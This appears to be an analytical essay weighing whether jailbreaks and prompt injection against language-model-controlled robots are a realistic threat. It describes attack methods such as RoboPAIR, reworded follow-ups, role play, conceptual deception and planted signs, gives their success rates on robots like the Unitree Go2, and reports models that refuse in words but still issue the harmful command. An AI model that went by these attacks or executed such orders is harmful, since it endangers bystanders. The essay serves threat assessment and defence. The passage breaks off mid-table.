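# What evidence would show whether robot jailbreaks are a realistic threat

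## How language models control robots, and what is in dispute

In a language-model-controlled robot, a language model chooses some or all of the robot's actions. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer a request in ordinary words with a reply, a plan or computer code. A vision-language model also takes in images. The best-known products that use these models are chatbots such as ChatGPT, but engineers have also connected the models to robot arms, wheeled vehicles, humanoids and four-legged machines. Some manufacturers now sell robots that take spoken orders this way.

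Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. This is called jailbreaking. A robot jailbreak is an input that makes a robot's model order an action that its safety training or instructions should have made it refuse. Researchers have produced robot jailbreaks in tests since at least 2024. Some of them see a danger in products already on the market, while other researchers who study the same kinds of robot worry more about missing passwords.

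### From a spoken request to a movement

The Unitree Go2 is a robot dog, on sale since July 2023, with a voice mode that runs on a language model. Outsiders know the inside of this product unusually well, because Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, extracted the instructions that the manufacturer had written for the model. A command takes this route:

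1. Speech recognition turns the owner's words into text.
2. The robot's software joins that text to a system prompt, which is standing text from the manufacturer that sets the model's role and lists what the robot can do. The Go2's system prompt, in Chinese, asks for a coquettish manner and lists 24 functions, among them walking a given distance, rolling over and taking a picture.
3. The combined text goes to the language model, almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time of the tests.
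4. The model returns a sentence or two for the owner and a short program made of calls to the listed functions. The robot runs the program.
5. A motion controller, which is conventional engineering software, converts each call into commands for the individual joints.

Many designs then feed the results of the robot's actions back to the model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the robot's sensors observe the result of each action, and the model uses this information to correct the rest of its plan. The language channel is the whole path by which words reach the model and influence the robot's actions. It starts at the microphone or keyboard, and also at the camera if the model can read the camera's images.

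A robot may also have safety layers outside the language model that limit its motion, such as obstacle avoidance, force limits or an emergency stop. How much they help depends on whether the model can change or override them. Robey and colleagues also tested a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle with a planner built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The planner could request movements through a fixed interface, but it could not adjust the sensors or override the conventional software underneath. On the Go2, the model's list of functions included a switch for the robot's obstacle avoidance. In one test, a jailbreak got the model to turn obstacle avoidance off, and the robot would then walk into whatever stood in its path.

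In the typical design, there is also little to stop an unsafe plan from reaching the motors. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced a request through a representative system in which a robot, a local server and a model in the cloud share the work. They found no component that independently checks whether a plan is safe. The user interface and the dispatching software check only that a message has the right form, so safety depends entirely on the model's training. This is an analysis of a diagram, and a careful manufacturer could add the missing check, but it describes the Go2's voice mode fairly well.

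The planner design has a younger rival, the vision-language-action model, which outputs motor commands directly. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the common structure. At each moment *t* the model takes in camera images and, in many systems, the positions of the robot's joints. It combines these observations *o* with the instruction *l* and produces a probability distribution over the next action *a*:

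π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *l*)

An action here is, for example, a joint torque or a small change in the gripper's position, and some models output a short sequence of future actions at once. Developers train most such models by behaviour cloning, in which they collect demonstrations, often by steering a robot remotely, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. A current example is the model that the company Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls a steerable generalist. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a group that supports research in this area, treats the move from modular pipelines to general robot models as a paradigm shift.

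The difference matters for jailbreaks in two ways. First, a planner outputs a readable list of steps, which a second program could inspect before the robot moves. A model that outputs torques produces no such list, so a guard has to check the motion itself. Second, behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate, and its objective has no term for refusing, so a model that learned its robot skills only in this way may have few refusals for a jailbreak to defeat. Li and colleagues warn that the language model inside still has its known weaknesses. All three systems in the 2024 tests used the model to plan, however, so their results may not carry over unchanged to robots of the newer design.

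### One delivery robot, four explanations

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels around an office building. It takes voice orders from the staff and reads door signs through its camera. One afternoon it drives into the chemistry laboratory, despite a standing instruction to keep out.

Perhaps an employee who is authorized to give the robot orders worded a request in a way that made the model disregard the standing instruction. That would be a robot jailbreak, because the words came from a user and the model should have refused.

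A visitor might tape a printed notice to a corridor wall, where the robot's camera picks it up and the model treats it as an order. This is prompt injection, in which someone other than the robot's user places instructions in what the robot reads, sees or hears, and the model follows them. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) studied injections through several sensory channels of a robot built on ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software. An injected notice can also lead the model to do something it should have refused, so prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but in a jailbreak the instructions come from the user.

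A third possibility is that an intruder found the robot's maintenance page open to everyone on the building's wireless network and used it to drive the robot through the door. This is a conventional compromise, meaning a takeover through an ordinary software, network or account flaw, and better refusal training would not have prevented it.

The most mundane explanation is a malfunction, in which the model confused two room numbers without any attack. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a model's average-case errors from deliberate jailbreaks. Small changes in wording can cause such errors. Huang and colleagues report that two harmless wordings of one command, to pick up a ball and to grab it, can produce different behaviour.

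Some real cases are hard to classify. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied the Reachy Mini Lite, a small talking robot from Pollen Robotics. Its management interface required no password, so any device on the same network could replace the system prompt, and the robot then followed the new instructions. The attack resembles prompt injection because false instructions steered the model, but it counts as a conventional compromise because the attacker did not use the conversation and had no refusal to overcome. Nagaraja and colleagues point to a combination of conventional compromise and jailbreaking, in which an outsider steals an operator's login and then attempts a jailbreak through the operator's interface.

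The four causes can be even harder to tell apart after an incident. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, no component keeps tamper-evident logs of prompts, plans and commands, so an investigator could not say with confidence whether a bad movement began with an operator's order, a model's error, a sensor reading or interference on the network. Anyone trying to count incidents by cause would have the same difficulty.

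### The two positions

The case that robot jailbreaks are a present danger comes mainly from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Their fullest statement is *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026. It argues that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, and that such robots therefore need layered safeguards that take account of context. A chatbot can refuse to give a bomb recipe no matter who asks, but whether a robot should walk forward or pour hot water depends on what is in front of it. A model that has only the words of the request cannot judge whether the action is safe. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account of the article from Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, senior author George Pappas contrasts pouring water into a mug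 with pouring it onto a hand. The remedies described there are explicit rules in the system prompt, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that covers safety.

Fazl Barez of Oxford, one of the co-authors, made the argument to a general audience in June in *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026). He stresses that the attacks needed only text and no tampering with hardware. The robots refused openly malicious commands but complied once the researchers framed the request as fiction. He wants safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

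The article and the essay are not separate bodies of evidence. According to the Pennsylvania account, the jailbreaks in the article come from earlier research, and the trials that Barez describes closely resemble those of 2024, when Robey was already calling the attacks "alarmingly easy" in ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. In the 2024 experiments, only the Go2 supports the claim about products already sold. Its voice mode was a shipping feature, and Robey and colleagues describe their result as the first successful jailbreak of a deployed commercial robot. The Jackal's planner ran in an academic laboratory, and the third system was an open-source driving model that watched short video clips. The Go2 result shows that a commercial product can be jailbroken, but it gives little indication of how many other products share the weakness.

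Akingbola and colleagues make the most direct argument on the other side, based on the Reachy Mini. The robot's language model resisted all eleven of their hand-written injection attempts, but both of their attacks on the configuration worked, and the whole sequence took under two seconds. They argue that what a model has learned to refuse is irrelevant if a stranger can rewrite its instructions, and they call authentication a prerequisite for model-level safety. They also searched public code for similar projects and found an unprotected control of the same general kind in ten of the eleven genuine applications whose source they could check.

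Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, also emphasizes conventional security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the Unitree G1 humanoid and reported that it continuously sent sensor data to outside servers and could serve as a platform for cyberattacks. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* quotes him calling Unitree's robots "genuine Trojan horses". He has a commercial interest in such warnings, though IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes his aim, and that of his co-authors Makris and Finisterre, as getting robot makers to take security seriously without overhyping it. Most of the cases in *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, likewise involve Bluetooth flaws, backdoors and hidden data transfers, and it gives only one paragraph to instructions planted in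 a robot's field of view.

None of these authors denies that jailbreaks are real, and only Akingbola and colleagues compare the two routes on one robot. Their evidence also has a weakness that critics find in jailbreak research. The visible effect of the successful attacks was that the robot answered in French or Spanish. The team suggests that an attacker could also misuse the camera or the motors, but did not verify this on the device. The code they surveyed came from hobbyists and students, not commercial products.

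A second sceptical argument is that today's robots can do too little for a jailbreak to matter much. It has some evidence behind it but no comparably explicit advocate. Huang and colleagues note that familiar chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots, because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. Barez himself gives an example of how limited current machines are. The humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds this year followed a pre-mapped track, in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it. However, Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, their automated attack, to produce only plans that the robot can execute, and every harmful task they tried on the Go2 was a combination of functions already on its list. Even just walking forward is enough to hurt someone on a staircase. Robots' limited abilities are therefore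 a better reason to expect limits on how bad the harm could be than to expect no harm.

The two positions hardly conflict as engineering advice. Akingbola and colleagues say that model safety and network security protect different boundaries and that a robot needs both. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim et al., 2026) calls for richer guardrail modules. The kind of brake Barez wants would stop a hijacked robot as well as a jailbroken one, provided the intruder cannot disable it.

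The main disagreement is about what attackers will do. As long as logging in to a robot is easy, a rational intruder will do that instead of trying to jailbreak its language model. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who are already allowed to speak to the robot, or to passers-by who can show it a printed sign. Neither group needs any technical skill. How many people in each group want a robot to do harm is a factual question that laboratory tests don't address.

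### Three pieces of arithmetic

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, under a stated definition of success. When Robey and colleagues directly asked the Go2 to perform seven harmful actions, five times each, it performed the requested action in 3 of 35 attempts, or about 9%. Two of the three successes were for covert surveillance, and five of the seven tasks had none, so the average doesn't describe any single task well.

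The result of a jailbreak test can depend on how success is defined. One prompt in the Reachy Mini tests led the robot to store a false claim of administrator authority in its memory. No unauthorised behaviour followed in that session, and Akingbola and colleagues reported no successes in eleven attempts. Counting the stored claim as a success would have made the result one in eleven.

If the reported count is accurate, zero successes in eleven attempts is still compatible with an attack that works one time in five. For a true success rate *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. No successes in *n* independent attempts therefore puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a limit called the zero-event bound. For eleven attempts the bound is 27% (the exact figure is 24%). Dorzhiev ran each injection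 100 times on each model, so a variant that failed every time would have a rate below about 3%. To put the bound below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row.

The bound applies only to attempts like the eleven prompts tested, which came from one team and are not a random sample of what a determined attacker would try. It does not cover an automated attack that keeps revising its wording. Akingbola and colleagues also warn against treating their result as evidence of general robustness.

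The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In the earlier example of the delivery robot in the laboratory, suppose a guard finds a notice addressed to robots taped up outside. If the chance of finding one is 90% when the cause was prompt injection and 1% when it was a malfunction, since people do put up odd signs, the ratio is 90. Multiplying this ratio by the odds before the discovery gives the new odds. If malfunctions had been 200 times as common as injections, the new odds of injection to malfunction are 90 to 200, so malfunction is still about twice as likely.

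By the same calculation, another laboratory jailbreak of a robot running an old model would be weak evidence. People on both sides already expect such an attack to work, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. One well-documented case of a stranger using a taped-up notice to send a customer's robot through the wrong door would shift the odds more than a tenth laboratory demonstration on a Go2, because such a case is much more probable if the threat is realistic than if it exists only in laboratories.

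## What makes a threat realistic

People can call a threat "realistic" on very different amounts of evidence. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, which grades each technique by maturity. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, the Go2 jailbreak would probably count as demonstrated, since the robot was a product on sale. Even a realized technique may be rare, because one incident is enough to earn that grade.

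*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets a lower standard, under which people who study an attack for security reasons should give at least one sufficiently motivating example of it, even if only a rough sketch. The delivery robot in the chemistry laboratory would meet this standard, but a sketch shows only that somebody could have a reason to attack. Robot jailbreaks are a realistic threat only if several things are true of the same robot at the same time.

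### Six premises

| Premise | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed robots let a language model choose actions | Product documents or a teardown in which the model's output starts movements | A model that only makes conversation while fixed software does the moving |
| Attackers can reach the language channel | Robots in public places that obey any voice or act on any sign | Robots that take orders only from a paired phone or a recognised speaker |
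| Attackers have a reason to use it rather than an easier method | Incidents in which people talked a robot into harm because they had no other way in | Incidents in which attackers who had both routes kept choosing the conventional one |
| The attack works on the product as sold | Success on a current, unmodified unit with the manufacturer's guards switched on | Repeated failure of a strong automated attack on such a unit |
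| The robot can carry out the action in that place | The full movement, completed in an ordinary home, ward or warehouse | Plans that call missing functions, or that end at a closed door |
| Harm follows despite the safety layers | Injury, damage or loss of privacy in an incident, or a damaging blow to a test dummy | Obstacle avoidance, force limits or a stop that ends the action in time |

The premises must all hold for the same robot, so studies that each support one premise on a different robot do not show that the threat is realistic. For example, a robot that talks to shoppers may follow anyone's instructions but be too light to hurt people, while a powerful robotic arm may accept commands only from a locked terminal.

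For the first premise, sales figures give only an upper limit on the number of robots that could be affected. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an essay by an investment firm, repeats a report that Unitree has shipped more than 37,000 four-legged and humanoid robots. The figure doesn't show how many of these robots let a language model start movements, or how many owners use the feature.

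The 2024 tests provide limited evidence on the second premise. Robey and colleagues read the prompts from their automated attack into the Go2's phone app. They acknowledge that their attacks on the Go2 and the Jackal require physical access, which they say makes an attack significantly harder. The tests therefore show what the owner, or someone holding the owner's phone, can make the robot do. Whether a passer-by could do the same depends on how the robot receives commands, which varies by product.

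The fourth premise can change with every software update. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results by Yeke and colleagues for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots, on RoboJailBench, a set of test instructions. RoboPAIR, the automated attack from 2024, succeeded in 81% of cases. RoboGuard, a guardrail proposed by Ravichandran and colleagues, reduced that rate to 31%. But with the guardrail in place, conceptual deception, an attack that describes a harmful act in harmless-sounding terms, still succeeded in 94% of cases. A result for the model alone therefore doesn't carry over to a product with a guardrail, and a guardrail that works against one attack may do little against another.

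On the fifth premise, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attack records, recommends scoring the plan and the outcome separately. The planning-layer success rate is the share of test tasks in which the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal. The execution-layer rate is the share in which the final physical state meets that goal. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a coarse measure of how often bad plans lead to bad outcomes. If 80 of 100 plans met the attacker's goal but 20 of the final states did, the ratio would be 0.25.

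Checking only whether the model refused can mislead in either direction. *BadRobot* (2024) found that existing chatbot jailbreaks rarely worked on models that control robots, and that the few that worked typically produced malicious text without any movement. Huang and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a model refuses in words but issues the harmful command.

The sixth premise depends on what counts as harm. A force limit protects a bystander from a blow but doesn't prevent a robot from photographing a bedroom. Sometimes the attacker wants the robot to stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted, and *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) treats such outcomes as being as serious as a jailbreak. Tricking a robot into standing still isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, because a robot should rarely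 refuse to stand still. But it could do harm in a hospital that relies on the robot to deliver medicines, and an emergency stop would not help.

### Expected harmful events in a year

Even if all six premises hold sometimes, the threat could be large or negligible depending on how often they hold together. The expected number of harmful events a year is a product of five factors:

*E* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *x* × *h*

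- *N* is the number of deployed robots whose movements a language model can start.
- *a* is the number of attempted jailbreaks per robot per year.
- *s* is the success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the model orders the forbidden action.
- *x* is executability, the share of those orders that the robot can carry out where it happens to be.
- *h* is the share of completed actions that cause harm despite the safety layers.

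The first premise sets *N*. The second and third together set *a*, since people attempt a jailbreak only if they can reach the language channel and have a reason to use it. The last three premises correspond to *s*, *x* and *h*.

Here is an example with invented figures. There are 10,000 robots, and each year one attempt occurs for every hundred of them. Ninety per cent of attempts succeed, the robot can carry out half of the resulting orders, and 2% of the completed actions do harm:

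10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.9

That is 100 attempts, 90 forbidden orders, 45 completed actions and 0.9 harmful events a year. If the events are independent, about 41% of years would pass without one (*e*⁻⁰·⁹).

None of these numbers comes from data, but the calculation shows which of them matter most. If a laboratory proved that the success rate was 100% rather than 90%, the estimate would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 harmful events a year. If a guard cut the success rate to 31%, as RoboGuard did against RoboPAIR, the estimate would fall to 0.31. The second factor, the number of attempts per robot, can change the estimate far more. One attempt for every ten robots gives 9 harmful events a year, and one for every ten thousand gives 0.009. If the chance of harm could also be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the estimate ranges from one event in about 2,200 years to almost one a week.

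Laboratory studies mostly measure *s*, one of the factors that matter least to this range. RoboPAIR's reported 100% success rate on three systems measures *s*, as do most of the percentages repeated in news coverage. Some studies also measure *x*, at least in simulation. No laboratory can measure *a*, because the researchers make all the attempts themselves. Counting published attacks doesn't measure *a* either. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers on a kind of attack reflects researchers' interest, not the attack's real-world probability.

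The last factor is also hard to measure, because researchers can't let a robot strike people to see how often it injures them. For high-risk physical tests, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speeds and forces, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions are right, but they make the test setting differ from a kitchen in the respects that determine *h*. Tests with dummies, or injury records from other machines of similar weight and speed, could narrow the range somewhat.

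Attempts can also differ greatly in effort. One RoboPAIR attempt could include up to ten rounds of rewording. For the Go2, the researchers ran these rounds on a computer before they spoke to the robot. Someone who says one rude sentence to a robot in a hotel lobby has also made an attempt, but with a much lower chance of success. If *s* comes from an automated attack, *a* should therefore include only the people who would go to that trouble.

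The formula also hides differences between attackers. Many people may tease a robot for a video, but they rarely want anyone to get hurt. Someone who wants to injure a particular person will wait until that person is in front of the machine. Calculating the product for each group and adding the results is therefore better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 10,000 robots face 100 pranks a year, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, and one malicious attempt with a 50% chance, while *s* and *x* stay at 0.9 and 0.5. The pranks then account for 0.045 expected harmful events a year and the malicious attempt for 0.225. A survey that found the pranks but missed the malicious attempt would miss most of the expected harm.

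### Would an attacker need a jailbreak?

According to the argument from easier alternatives, *a* is close to zero because attackers take the easiest route to the harm. Someone standing beside a robot can push it over, pick up its remote control or do the harm by hand, and someone who can take over its software can command the motors directly. Hardly any attackers would then have a reason to jailbreak the language model.

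There is decent evidence that attackers can take over robots through conventional hacking. Activant Capital describes a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree models that gave an attacker full control, with every affected unit sharing one secret key. It also reports that strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and drove them around people's homes. In *I jailbroke a robot's brain with one sentence*, the software developer theproductionagent considers a secret key built into the software a bigger danger to most robots in use than any unusual attack on their AI models. The developer built a tool for testing such attacks, so this concession carries a little weight, although no count supports it.

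Some attackers can reach the language channel but nothing easier, so the argument doesn't always hold. The attacker in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* cannot speak to the robot, type to it or touch it, and can only write on surfaces, stick things to them or project images onto them, or get staff to do so. Such an attacker doesn't need to be present when the robot passes, and one notice can reach every robot that uses the corridor. CHAI, an attack that uses signs, has worked in tests. But in theproductionagent's small simulated test, which used one model and one task, instructions planted in the scene had no effect.

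Shared voice interfaces are another exception. Any visitor standing next to a reception robot can kick it, but a visitor who can give it orders might get it to fetch something from a room the visitor can't enter. The argument from easier alternatives still seems right for an attacker who only wants to break a window or hurt someone nearby.

The third exception is people without technical skill. Akingbola and colleagues list household guests, students and visitors to care homes among those who could rewrite the Reachy Mini's instructions over a shared wireless network. The attack needs little more than a browser or a short script, but the attacker must know what to send. It also fails on networks that stop connected devices from reaching one another, as many guest networks do. On such a network, a visitor who wants to misuse the robot may only be able to try by talking to it, and finding words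 that work may be hard. *BadRobot*'s results suggest that wordings copied from chatbot forums would often fail.

AI tools may be weakening this third exception. In *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, published in March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and seven colleagues used an AI agent called CAI to look for security flaws in a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton for walking and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The agent started with only each product's name. A human operator supervised it and stepped in for safety reasons when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems.

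The team reports 9 vulnerabilities in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. It rated 30 of the 38 as critical or high in severity. The lawnmower's flaws exposed 267 connected machines, and the team confirmed that it could send commands to any robot in the fleet. An attacker within Bluetooth range of the window cleaner might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass. None of this required jailbreaking a model. The work took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

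The study concludes that anyone with access to current AI tools can now do what used to take deep knowledge of robotics. Its evidence for that is weaker than its evidence that the robots were insecure. The times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison. The team also works mainly for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI. An independent human team reached similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, so experts were not slow, at least on that machine. More importantly, security professionals guided the agent, so the study does not show how far a novice would have got with the same tool.

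Still, the direction is plausible, and it favours the sceptics. If an angry neighbour can ask an AI agent to find a way into a lawnmower, even an unskilled one no longer has to rely on talking to the machine. But AI tools also make jailbreaking easier. RoboPAIR itself used GPT-4 to write and score its prompts. The third premise depends on the relative difficulty of the two routes, which the 2026 study can't show because its three machines take commands through apps and conventional software. A fairer test would give novices one robot that accepts spoken orders, an AI assistant and an afternoon, then count how many succeeded by each route. If nearly all of them got in through the network, the sceptics' argument would cover unskilled attackers too.

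Easier hacking would not stop people who can reach the robot only by voice or sign from attacking it. It would reduce the share of attacks that are jailbreaks, but the total number of attacks on robots might well go up.

### Is "walk forward" a jailbreak?

Whether an order such as "walk forward" is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings. This makes it hard to say which orders a robot should refuse, and therefore which attacks are jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues point out that even a request to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot is carrying one.

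Suppose someone tells a robot to walk forward, and it walks into a child. Whether this is a jailbreak depends on the information the model received, because a jailbreak requires an order that the model should have refused. If the model received camera images showing the child, it should have refused, and the order counts as a jailbreak on a literal reading even though the speaker used no trick. If it received only text, it had no grounds for refusing. The event is then a misuse of the robot or a failure of its obstacle avoidance, and refusal training would not have prevented it.

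One attack in the 2024 tests is close to the line between a jailbreak and an ordinary command. The researchers first asked for something openly harmful, and the robot refused. They then asked for the same movements without the harmful details, while the first request was still in the model's memory, and the robot usually complied. In a new conversation, the second request would have been an ordinary command. But the first request had already revealed the harmful purpose, so the model should have refused, and "jailbreak" is a fair description.

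The bomb test also shows that a jailbreak can add little to what an attacker could already do. In the example that Robey and colleagues give, success meant that the Go2 walked forward one metre and sat down. The jailbreak was needed only because the request mentioned a bomb. An attacker who had really loaded a robot with something dangerous could leave that out, and the model would have no reason to refuse.

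A jailbreak is more useful when the attacker needs the model's judgement. The Jackal's planner had to work out where in its surroundings an explosion would do the most damage, and an attacker can't easily ask for that without revealing the purpose. The same is true of a request to hide and watch people. As manufacturers build robots that accept goals and plan the movements themselves, more of the harmful uses will probably depend on the model's judgement, and getting past a refusal will be more useful to an attacker than it was on the Go2.

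Some requests fall between these cases because they sound harmless but would have unsafe physical effects. *AuthGuard-R* cites an attack called Blindfold that uses such requests. On RoboJailBench, conceptual deception succeeded 94% of the time even with a guardrail in place, which suggests that current defences handle these requests badly.

Because such simple attacks succeed, Robey and colleagues call robots controlled by language models fundamentally unaligned, even for inputs that are not adversarial, and ask whether automated jailbreaking is necessary at all. Someone worried about robots can conclude that the danger is greater than the word "jailbreak" suggests, since an attacker may need no special wording. A sceptic can reply that the remedy is then a sensor that detects the child, and that the model's resistance to clever prompts matters little. Both seem right for orders like "walk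 forward". For these orders *s* is close to one on any robot that works properly, so a jailbreak test adds almost no information. The expected harm then depends on how many people would give such an order with bad intent and on whether the safety layers stop the robot in time.

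## What laboratory demonstrations show

Laboratory tests of robot jailbreaks since 2024 vary widely in how closely the systems tested resemble a purchased robot in use. Readers can learn little about this from a headline success rate.

### RoboPAIR in 2024

Robey and colleagues ran the best-known tests, on three systems to which they had different levels of access. They had the complete program for Dolphins, NVIDIA's open-source driving model. They knew the system prompt and design of the Clearpath Jackal's planner, and they could only talk to the Unitree Go2. Huang and colleagues' survey rates attacks with complete access as the least practical kind, because outside the laboratory they usually require an insider or a leak. The Go2 results are therefore the most relevant to robots in use.

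The team picked seven harmful tasks for each system and tried every method five times on each task, for 35 trials per method. The Jackal and the Go2 had the same seven tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, spying on people and colliding with someone. Dolphins received short video clips and requests for dangerous driving plans.

The simplest method was to ask directly. In the follow-up method, the team reworded the request after a refusal and left out the harmful details. The template method placed the request inside a fixed piece of text designed to defeat refusals. PAIR, an automated attack on chatbots, and RoboPAIR, its adaptation for robots, wrote their own prompts. The numbers of successful trials, out of 35, were:

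| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reworded follow-up | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, the target model answers, and another model scores the answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it complies. The attacker gets the score and tries again. When PAIR was used against robots, the target often answered with a story, an essay, or a program that called functions the robot doesn't have. RoboPAIR gives the attacker a list of the robot's functions and adds a checker that scores whether the robot could run the answer. RoboPAIR stops when both scores reach 10, or after ten rounds. On the Go2, these changes raised the number of successes from 17 to 35.

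However, the fixed template reached 31 without any automation, and the follow-up reached 34. Neither takes much skill. In 2024, the main obstacle to attacking a Go2 was getting to speak to the robot as its user.

Success meant something different on each system. Dolphins only had to write a dangerous plan, and no vehicle moved. The Jackal had to take steps towards the task, such as searching its map for the place where a bomb would do the most damage. The Go2 had to physically make the requested movement. Two human experts checked the results. None of these definitions required injury or damage, so the 100% in the last row is a compliance rate.

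The attack on the Go2 also took some preparation. The team ran RoboPAIR on a computer, using the system prompt they had extracted, and then read the resulting prompts aloud to the robot. They inferred from the robot's own answers and the feature's release date that the Go2 used GPT-3.5. Neither clue is conclusive, so they repeated the search with GPT-4, and those prompts also succeeded in all 35 trials.

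Robey and colleagues noted that the attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 need physical access. In 2024, they thought the technology did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk, because none of the three systems understood its surroundings well enough to do harm without targeted prompts and the right circumstances.

### How much 35 out of 35 proves

Even after 35 successes in 35 trials, the true success rate could be below 100%. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 35 successes in a row is *p*³⁵. The usual 95% interval for a success rate allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* for which this chance equals 2.5%:

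*p* = 0.025^(1/35) ≈ 0.90

Trials on the same task are probably not independent, though. PAIR had five successes on the Jackal, all on one task, covert surveillance. If every trial had had the same chance of success, all five would fall on a single task only about once in 46,000 times. Some tasks are evidently easy for a given method and others hard, so repeat trials of one task add little information to the first.

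In the extreme case, the five trials of a task always give the same result, and the test amounts to only seven observations:

*p* = 0.025^(1/7) ≈ 0.59

A standard approximation covers the cases in between. If each task has *m* trials and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* trials carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 35 trials, five per task and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 12, and the lower limit is about 73%.

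These limits do not apply to tasks unlike the seven in the test. The researchers chose those tasks, and the Go2 was capable of all of them. A sample of what a malicious person might ask for would include many things that a robot dog cannot do.

Even so, a success rate of 59% instead of 90% would cut the expected number of harmful events per year by only about a third.

### From words to movement

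*BadRobot* gives two explanations for why existing chatbot jailbreaks failed to make robots move. First, the system prompt tells the model to act as a robot's assistant, and this role often conflicts with the one in the jailbreak text. Second, the harmful requests came from lists of topics that chatbots must avoid, so even a model that complied had no physical action to carry out.

They therefore wrote 277 harmful requests, mostly for things a robot could physically do, and designed three attacks of their own. The first uses role play. The second exploits models that refuse in words but still return the movement command, which may happen because safety training covers conversation better than code. The third is conceptual deception, the attack that did so well against a guardrail on RoboJailBench.

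The attacker in these tests knows nothing about the model and can only speak to the robot, which is closer to an ordinary visitor's position than RoboPAIR's offline search is. The team reports successes on several research systems and on a real robotic arm, but it had built the arm's control system itself, copying a common research design, rather than using one sold by a manufacturer.

*BadRobot*'s formal definition of a jailbreak is also broad. Let *S*ₗ be 1 if the robot's words are safe and 0 if they are not, and let *S*ₐ be the same for its actions. A jailbreak occurs whenever

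*S*ₗ × *S*ₐ = 0

Under the paper's full definition, a robot that insults someone while standing still counts as jailbroken. The paper concentrates on actions, but a success rate based on that definition would be poor evidence of physical danger.

A separate team, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), studied the step from plan to movement in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. Their attack, Blindfold, uses a language model on the attacker's own computer to turn a harmful goal into a series of ordinary-looking actions. A small program checks whether each action is possible, for example whether the robot's gripper is free, and sends faulty plans back for correction. The attacker then gets one attempt at the real target. The team assumes that the attacker has seen the room beforehand and that anyone may give the robot orders, as in some shopping centres and factories.

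The team reports two rates, much like the pair that Liu and colleagues recommend. One is the share of prompts that get past the model's refusals and safeguards. The other is the share of those prompts that go on to achieve the intended physical result. Multiplying them gives the share of all attempts that achieve it. In simulation, with GPT-4o as the target, the results were:

| Version of the attack | Got past the safeguards | Of those, achieved the result | Of all attempts |
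| --- | --- | --- | --- |
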